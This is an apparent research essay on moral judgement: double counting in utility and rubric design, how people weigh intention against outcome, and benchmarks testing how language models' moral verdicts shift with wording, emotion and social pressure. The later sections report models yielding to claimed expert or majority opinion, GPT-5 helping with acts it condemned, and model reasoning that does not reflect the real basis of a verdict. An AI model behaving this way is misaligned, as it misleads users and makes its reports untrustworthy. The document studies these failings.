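*Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) shows that some theories cannot be converted. Suppose an act is permissible if it produces at least 80 per cent as much welfare as the best alternative. If the options are worth 80, 100 and 120, the minimum is 96, so the option worth 80 is forbidden and the one worth 100 is permitted. If an option worth 60 replaces the one worth 120, the minimum falls to 80, and both are permitted. A rule that permits only the top-ranked options cannot give both results, because the option worth 80 would have to rank below the one worth 100 in the first case and level with it in the second.

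Brown also excludes theories on which every available act can be wrong, since a complete ranking of a finite list always has at least one best option. He also excludes theories that give people different aims, because they leave no single good that everyone should maximise. Portmore accepts a separate ranking for each person, and a programmer could easily supply one. The other two limits matter more in practice. For example, a program with one fixed utility function could not report that every option is wrong.

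A single function does not prevent double counting, because a programmer can still list a fine and the disapproval it expresses as two bad features of one outcome. Brown describes a procedure that divides the world into parts that do not overlap, scores each part and adds the scores. But he follows the philosopher G. E. Moore in warning that a whole may be worth more or less than the sum of its parts, and he prefers to value whole worlds. This avoids double counting, but even with only 20 yes-or-no features, a programmer would have to score more than a million combinations.

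Critics also object that the method reverses the order of explanation. E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, it is because breaking a promise is wrong. A designer who sets the utilities to match verdicts already reached cannot then use those utilities to justify the verdicts.

### Counting each input once

A different remedy is to fix the order of the calculation:

1. Predict the act's benefits and harms, leaving out any punishment of the agent.
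2. Infer what the agent intended, taking into account any punishment the agent expected.
3. Judge the act and the agent.
4. Work out which sanction, if any, the agent deserves.

In the example with the fine, the act scores 10 − 6 = +4 at the first step. The fine matters only for understanding the agent's choice and deciding on a response. If prison would harm an offender's children, the program counts that harm when it judges the decision to imprison, not when it judges the crime.

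People who write grading criteria for language models use similar safeguards. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) includes a guideline against penalising the same error more than once. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a filter that rejects a new criterion if an existing one covers at least 70 per cent of its meaning. Overlaps are not always obvious. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a reward for doing something and a penalty for failing to do it can assess the same behaviour.

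Overlapping criteria can still outweigh an essential one when criteria are weighted by importance. Yang and colleagues ask a language model which criterion in each pair matters more and calculate weights from its answers. Their method identified people's preferred answers more accurately than equal weights did. But if an essential criterion gets twice the weight of each of three overlapping ones, its weight is 0.4 and theirs are 0.2 each, so together they outweigh it by 0.6 to 0.4.

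One argument against merging criteria is that agreement between criteria written from different points of view may be a sign that something is important. For this reason, the method in *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) removes only exact duplicates. Such agreement is a good reason to be more confident that a consideration matters, but not to count it more than once. If ten neighbours independently report the same broken window, the program should be more confident that the window is broken, but should still count it as one broken window.

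If a program learns to recognise intention from people's answers to cases like the chairman's, its intention score will include their judgement of the outcome. Ordering the program's steps cannot separate the two.

### Separate verdicts

A program can also give separate verdicts instead of a single score. It could report that the witness should testify, deserves little admiration for doing so and will probably face hostility from the neighbours. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly give causation, blameworthiness and intention separate definitions. The same harm can then affect both permissibility and blame without distorting either, as long as nobody adds the two verdicts together.

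This seems the best default, because most decisions need only one of the verdicts. A machine choosing its own act needs a verdict on which options are permissible, while a court deciding on a sentence needs one on how much blame the offender deserves. The ordered calculation is still useful for combining the inputs to each verdict. For example, if the neighbours might attack the witness, a program giving advice should count that danger once, as a possible consequence of testifying, and should not also treat their hostility as evidence that testifying is wrong.

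## How people and language models weigh outcomes and intentions

To match people's judgements, a program that gives separate verdicts on permissibility, blame and punishment has to weigh outcomes and intentions differently for each. Psychologists have measured these weights by changing one fact at a time in short stories and asking people to rate what the agent did. Researchers now test language models in much the same way. They have to change the text and see whether the verdict changes, because a language model has no separate slots for outcome, intention and social disapproval.

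### Belief, desire and harm

*Crime and punishment: Distinguishing the roles of causal and intentional analyses in moral judgment* (Cushman, 2008) compares two drunk drivers who lose control on snowy roads. Hal hits a tree, while Peter hits and kills a girl. In Massachusetts, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter two and a half to 15 years in prison, although they had behaved equally badly.

To find out which judgements depend on this kind of luck, Cushman wrote stories that varied three facts independently: whether the agent believed the act would cause harm, whether the agent wanted harm, and whether harm occurred. In one story, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand or thinks it won't. She either wants to burn the hand or only wants to join the metal. The partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time.

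Each of these eight combinations appeared in eight settings, for a total of 64 stories. Each participant read eight stories and answered the same question about each one on a seven-point scale. Each question had 160 participants. The table shows the share of the variation in average ratings that each fact explained.

| Judgement | Belief | Desire | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
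| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The agent's belief that harm would follow changed wrongness ratings about 4.5 times as much as actual harm did, but blame ratings only about 1.5 times as much. These figures are square roots of the ratios of variance explained. Each fact was true in half the stories, so the variance it explains grows with the square of the difference it made to the ratings. Belief also mattered more than desire for every judgement. Cushman finds this intuitive, because it is wrong to serve a guest a cake one believes to be poisonous, even without wishing the guest harm.

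The matching results for wrongness and permissibility do not prove that they are the same judgement. Cushman asked about acts already performed and used graded scales, and Malle suspects that this combination makes different questions look alike. The percentages also depend on how strongly the stories varied each fact, so a designer cannot copy them as fixed weights. Harm might well have a larger share in stories about deaths instead of burns.

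In another experiment, Cushman changed the stories in which the agent did no harm. Jenny's partner still lets go in time, but then picks up another piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. When agents had tried to cause harm, people blamed them less in this version than when nobody got hurt, although the act and the intention were the same. Whether the agent caused the harm explained 56 per cent of the variation in judgements of blame and 36 per cent in those of punishment, but only 6 per cent in those of wrongness.

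Cushman explains this with two mental processes. One starts from the act and evaluates what the agent believed and wanted, while the other starts from a harm and traces it to whoever caused it. When the partner gets burned by other metal, the second process identifies a different cause and assigns Jenny no blame. When nobody gets hurt, there is no harm to trace, so people rely more on her intention. A program that only adds a score for intention to a score for harm would not reproduce this difference, because it does not represent who caused the harm. *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments* later found a similar pattern for punishment. The effect of intention depended on whether the agent had caused the outcome, but not on whether the outcome was harmful.

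Harm can also affect blame indirectly, because people who hear about a bad accident may infer that somebody was careless. Kupfer and colleagues describe research by Kneer and Machery in which people saw more negligence when the harm was severe, and recommended harsher penalties even after the researchers controlled for perceived negligence. A program can represent the inference about negligence by raising its estimate of the agent's carelessness when the harm is severe. The remaining increase in penalties is a direct response to luck, which a designer may want the program to predict without imitating it.

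Intention matters less for praise than for blame. According to Kupfer and colleagues, when an outcome is out of an agent's control, people blame the agent much less if it is harmful, but do not reduce praise in the same way if it is good. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure assigns no praise for unintended outcomes, so it is probably stricter than most people.

### Children and people under mental load

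People weigh outcomes and intentions differently at different ages. In the research that Kupfer and colleagues review, three-year-olds often blame accidental and deliberate harm equally. By four or five, children are less likely to call an accident "naughty", but they still base punishment on the outcome until about seven. People between about 60 and 90 condemn accidents more harshly than younger adults do. The change during childhood is a matter of degree. Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) cite some evidence that preschool children respond to intent, and studies in which adults respond to outcomes even when nobody meant any harm.

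Young children who judge actions by their outcomes may still understand intentions. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that these children expect people to take care and so treat accidents as negligence. In support of this, children judge accidents more harshly when the person was careless.

Adults judge more like young children when they have to do something else at the same time. In *A non-mentalistic cause-based heuristic in human social evaluations*, participants watched cartoons in which one character accidentally harmed another. People normally judge such accidents leniently, but participants with a difficult second task judged them harshly. The second task had not made intentions any harder to detect than causes, so participants seem to have noticed the innocent intention but given it less weight. *The Effect of Cognitive Load on Intent-Based Moral Judgment* (2021) also reports that adults'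 judgements become notably more outcome-based under cognitive load. Kupfer and colleagues report that load makes people judge accidents more harshly but does not change how they judge failed attempts.

A model fitted to hurried survey answers could learn to weigh outcomes more heavily than the same people would if they took time to reflect. Cushman excluded participants who answered any question in under four seconds, but this filter removes only the most hurried participants.

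### Character, deed and consequences

*Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, 2018) presents the agent-deed-consequence model, in which people make moral judgements by combining evaluations of a person's character and intentions, the act, and its results.

They tested the model with two stories. In the low-stakes story, a doctor tells a man that he may have syphilis. The man has been either loyal or unfaithful to his wife, and he either tells her the truth about the doctor's suspicion or lies. He then turns out to be either healthy or ill, and if he is ill, his wife has symptoms. In the high-stakes story, an airline passenger wants either to protect people or to keep stolen jewels. He calms or cripples a hijacker, and the people on board then survive or die.

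In the low-stakes experiment, a good agent, a good deed and good consequences each made people's judgements more favourable, and the effects depended partly on one another. In the high-stakes experiment, the three effects differed in strength. Age, sex, education and social status made no difference.

The strength of each effect may partly reflect how the researchers wrote the stories. In a pretest, members of philosophy networks rated how bad each element was. The table gives the difference between the good and bad versions, in standard deviations.

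| Element | Syphilis story | Hijacking story |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1.13 | 0.74 |
| Deed | 1.43 | 1.16 |
| Consequences | 0.65 | 1.02 |

The outcomes differ more in the hijacking story, and the agents differ less. This alone could make consequences matter more in it, even if people do not care more about consequences when the stakes are high.

The "agent" element also mixes the man's character with his motive, but a program should separate the two. His past infidelity is evidence of his character, though it doesn't show why he lies about the doctor's suspicion. The story also varies the wife's symptoms as the outcome, and the lie being judged may not have caused them.

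*Cooperative behavior in the workplace* later tested the same model. When the deed was good, good intentions and good consequences made people's judgements even more favourable, but when it was bad, neither appeared to make any difference. A rule can reproduce this pattern if it checks the deed first and considers intentions and consequences only when the deed is good, whereas a weighted sum cannot, because it gives a good intention the same credit whatever the deed. Cushman, however, found that the effects of belief, desire and harm were mostly additive. The best rule for predicting people's judgements therefore seems to depend on which features vary.

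### Judging people and judging machines

In *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021), César Hidalgo and colleagues described the same events to two groups of people, but the agent was a person for one group and a machine for the other. Across dozens of scenarios, they found that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. This suggests that a well-meaning driver would get some credit for good intentions after an accident, while a self-driving car would get much less.

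If a robot predicted reactions to its own mistakes using weights fitted to judgements about people, it would therefore overestimate how lenient the reactions would be. People may judge machines more strictly because they doubt that a machine has intentions at all, or because they think a dangerous product needs fixing whatever its makers intended. This does not mean that machines deserve stricter treatment.

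### Testing language models with controlled stories

*Moral Stories* by Emelin and colleagues (2020), an early dataset for language models, labels the elements of each story separately. Each story states a norm, a situation and a character's intention, then gives one action that follows the norm and one that breaks it, with a consequence for each. Researchers can hide some of these elements from a model to see which ones help it. But both actions serve the same intention, so a model can tell them apart without weighing intention.

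In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) generated stories from causal graphs so that they could change one relationship at a time. In one story, an architect called Noor renovates a park, and residents temporarily lose a place they love. The researchers varied whether the loss was a means to the improvement or a side effect, whether it depended on Noor or would have happened anyway because of a city order, and whether Noor did the work herself or failed to stop a colleague from doing it. GPT-4 supplied the details for 50 scenarios, each in eight versions. It could not reliably distinguish means from side effects while writing, so the researchers had it generate the two kinds separately.

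One hundred people then rated ten scenarios with mild harms. They judged the agent's conduct less permissible, and the harm more intended, when the harm was a means to an end and also when it was avoidable. Avoidability had an estimated effect of 0.24 on permissibility and 0.33 on intention, compared with 0.09 and 0.19 for harm as a means. Ratings did not clearly differ between agents who acted and agents who failed to prevent somebody else from acting.

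GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed broadly the same pattern, and their ratings correlated with people's. But the link between intention and permissibility was weaker in the models than in people. The two models' ratings also correlated less with each other for intention (0.30) than for permissibility (0.63), so their permissibility ratings could be similar even when their intention ratings differed. The test used only ten mild scenarios, and both models are now long out of date.

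### Verdicts that change with the wording

Later studies examine whether a model gives the same verdict when the facts of a case are unchanged. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A separate model rewrote each post in 11 ways, and GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault.

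The researchers also changed how they asked for a verdict. The last three rows of the table come from a smaller sample of 100 unaltered posts.

| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (repeating the question) | 8.3% |
| Adding, removing or altering a trivial detail | 7.5% |
| Adding a hint about who was to blame | 10.8% |
| Retelling the post from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for an explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
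| Moving the instructions to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| Giving only the post, with no instructions | 55.0% |

Trivial edits to the post changed no more verdicts than repeating the question did. Retelling the post changed many more, although the retold versions kept the underlying conflict. Two reviewers checked 100 of these versions and agreed that all of them kept it.

Verdicts of "no one at fault" changed in 54.0 per cent of cases, compared with 8.9 per cent for "other at fault". Elsewhere the paper gives the first figure as 30.2 per cent, still more than three times the second. The models chose "other at fault" for more than half of the original posts, so a model whose verdict is unstable is likely to end up choosing it.

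In one post, a man tried to talk his girlfriend out of a cup of tea because caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. After Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three models blamed him. The change may not be a mistake, because his defensiveness could be evidence of how he treated her. A different verdict is harder to justify when only the point of view changes. The researchers did not test whether people's verdicts would change too, so the study does not show that models are less consistent than people.

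The last row of the table matters for ordinary users, who seldom ask a chatbot to pick from a list of verdicts. Without instructions, the share of answers that blamed the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 per cent in a larger sample. The 9.2 per cent figure is approximate because another model sorted the free-form answers into verdicts, and human reviewers agreed on only 66 per cent of the answers they checked. Still, a model that often blames the narrator in a benchmark may mostly reassure users in conversation.

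Models that reason at length before answering had the same problem. Across o3-mini, Claude with extended thinking, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B, 19.4 per cent of verdicts changed.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' answers, and concluded that some earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not hold. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measured related biases in newer models and found them close to zero in GPT-5.5 when it reasoned before answering, but clearly present in GPT-5.6 Luna when it answered without reasoning. Flip rates from older models may therefore not apply to the newest ones.

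### Changes that should matter and changes that should not

Some changes in a story ought to affect the verdict, so a consistent verdict is not always a good one. For example, many people would refuse to smuggle medicine for a stranger but might do it for their own child. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o-mini, on 302 dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. They altered the dilemmas by spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with people close to the agent. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

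In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people's willingness to break the rule rose by 12.2 points when doing so would help someone close to them, 10.5 points when the suffering was vivid and 8.3 points when the benefits were explicit. Most models instead responded most strongly to explicit benefits.

Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the changes as people did. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B agreed with people on 35 per cent of the original dilemmas, and its responses to vivid suffering correlated with theirs at 0.61. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 65 per cent, but its correlation was lower, at 0.50. With at most 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, and most of the correlations in the comparison of leading models were lower than that.

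Other changes to a moral question should not affect the answer. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short texts about unrelated experiences, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell, before moral questions given to Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and GPT-4.1. Unpleasant texts made Llama about 30 percentage points less likely to choose the clearly right action. But compared with neutral texts, unpleasant ones lowered that probability by at most 9 points in any model, so much of the effect probably came from adding any text at all.

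The mood of the text mattered more when models judged other people's everyday behaviour. An unpleasant text made Gemma 48 points more likely to call the behaviour wrong compared with no text, and 53 points more likely compared with a neutral text. On long Reddit posts, the direction of the effects varied between models.

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, gave the emotion to the person in the story instead. In one example, the narrator feels either joy or remorse while buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. They tested seven models: GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-OSS-20B, two versions of Qwen3 and two of Llama 3. On a seven-point scale of acceptability, positive emotions raised ratings by up to 1.21 points and negative ones lowered them by up to 1.15. Qwen3-8B showed the largest change in both directions,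 while GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash changed much less. In a separate test, emotions reversed the order of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20 per cent of cases.

An agent's feelings can be evidence of what the agent wanted, which may explain why remorse raised acceptability even though it is a negative emotion. But the human annotators in the study did not show the models' systematic shifts, so the models probably gave these cues too much weight.

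Emotion can also affect the judge. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) either prompted models to simulate an emotion or changed their internal activity in a direction associated with it. Under induced anger, Qwen3-4B recommended more severe punishment in legal cases. Under induced disgust, it condemned acts more strongly, though it still condemned acts more when it rated them as more harmful. Anger also makes people blame and punish more, but few people would want a machine to copy this tendency when it advises on sentencing.

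Social approval, the third input, can sway models even when nobody gives a reason. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen) that experts or a majority favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, pressure towards the correct answer corrected 40 per cent of wrong answers, while pressure away from it made 32 per cent of correct answers wrong. On moral questions, both figures were about 37 per cent.

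Kim and Flanigan conclude that models cannot tell helpful moral pressure from misleading pressure. Their evidence is weak, because the models' original moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. If a model's answers are unrelated to the benchmark's, pressure in either direction should have about the same effect. The experiment does show how far opinion alone can sway a model. Of the moral answers that had matched the benchmark, misleading pressure changed only 10 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B but 68 per cent for GPT-4o-mini.

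### Agreement without the right reasons

A model can agree with people without weighing intentions as they do. Suppose that in 80 of a test's 100 stories, a malicious act causes harm or an innocent act causes none, and in the other 20, an innocent act causes harm or a malicious one fails. If people judge wrongness by intention alone, a program that looks only at harm will agree with them on the first 80 stories and disagree on the other 20. If the test had equal numbers of all four combinations, as Cushman's design does, the program would agree with them on only half the stories.

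Researchers do not appear to have published a test of this kind on the newest models. The nearest is *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which compared models' and people's judgements of patients who engaged in harmful behaviour. The models rated the patients' responsibility much as people did, and both lowered their ratings when a patient stopped the behaviour after diagnosis. But the models were much less likely than people to judge the patient at fault. The experiment did not set a good intention against a bad outcome, so it does not show how these models weigh the two.

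*Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* examined what predicts how wrong models rate morally questionable acts. The ratings followed how much an act would bother someone, not how much harm it seemed to do, which resembles human moral intuition. GPT-5 consistently condemned the acts but often helped users make them possible when asked. It always refused in a comparison case where the user stated a malicious intention. An explicit bad intention thus seems to have influenced GPT-5's actions more than its own judgement that an act was wrong did.

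A model's written reasoning does not reliably show why it reached its verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for signs that reasoning models had rechecked their conclusions. Verdicts agreed across the three ways of asking 38 per cent of the time when these signs appeared under all three, and 76 per cent of the time when they appeared under none. Rechecking may not have caused the disagreement, because difficult dilemmas probably lead to more of both. Still, a long explanation that looks careful is not a sign that the model would give the same verdict if the question were worded differently.

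### Testing for moral competence

Sauter and Schirmer cite a 2026 proposal by Haas and colleagues to test moral competence by examining how models respond to the many moral and non-moral factors that bear on a decision. A competent model should change its verdict when a relevant fact changes and keep it when an irrelevant one does. A test needs to include both kinds of change, because otherwise a model could pass by never changing its verdict or by always changing it.

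One could build such a test from the methods already described. The stories would vary belief, desire, causation and harm independently, giving 16 versions of each setting. With three wordings and two ways of asking, a model would answer 96 questions per setting. That many would be tedious for a person, so each human participant would see only a few versions, as in Cushman's experiments. Researchers could then compare how much each fact changes the verdicts of people and models.

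Short stories would still not test whether a model can pick out the relevant facts, because their authors have already done so. Someone who asks for advice may bury the important fact in a long complaint or not mention it at all. A fuller test would include long accounts with irrelevant detail, and some in which the right response is to ask a question. It would also compare a model's verdicts with its actions, since GPT-5 often helped with acts it condemned.

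Human answers cannot be the only standard for such a test, because people judge accidents more harshly when they themselves are distracted and recommend harsher punishment when they are angry. A model that reproduced both effects would match human judgement more closely but give worse advice.

### Letting an explicit model combine the features

Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine propose a hybrid system in which a language model extracts morally relevant features from a text and an explicit cognitive model combines them to predict human judgement. Li and colleagues' system for screening chatbot prompts, which has 28 fitted weights, has a similar structure.

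Suppose, for example, that a language model labels whether the agent in a story expected harm, wanted it and caused it. The explicit model then adds a weight for each feature that is present. The weights are the square roots of the percentages in Cushman's first experiment, scaled to add up to 1 for each judgement. For wrongness, they are 0.55 for belief, 0.32 for desire and 0.12 for harm. For blame, they are 0.46, 0.23 and 0.31.

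| Features reported | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Harm only (an accident) | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Belief and desire (a failed attempt) | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Belief and harm (harm expected but not wanted) | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The same features produce different verdicts because each kind of judgement has its own weights. Anyone can inspect these weights to see why the accident gets more blame than its wrongness score alone would suggest. A designer who thinks luck should not affect blame can set the weight on harm to zero without retraining the language model.

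The verdict depends on accurate features, though. If the language model wrongly labels the accident as one the agent expected, the wrongness score rises from 0.12 to 0.68. Retelling a story from another point of view could cause this kind of error, so a hybrid can still give unstable verdicts. But a reviewer can check the belief label against the story and correct it, which is much harder when a model produces only a verdict.

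If the language model shows the Knobe effect, it may label a side effect as intended because the side effect is bad, and the explicit model will then count the harm twice. Asking separately what the agent expected and what the agent wanted may reduce this problem, because neither question requires a judgement about whether the harm was intentional.

The explicit model also uses only the features its designers chose. It doesn't include a weight for norms, for example, so the system would judge a broken promise only by the harm it caused and what the agent expected and wanted. A designer could add a feature for broken norms, but would need new data to set its weight, because Cushman's stories did not vary norms.
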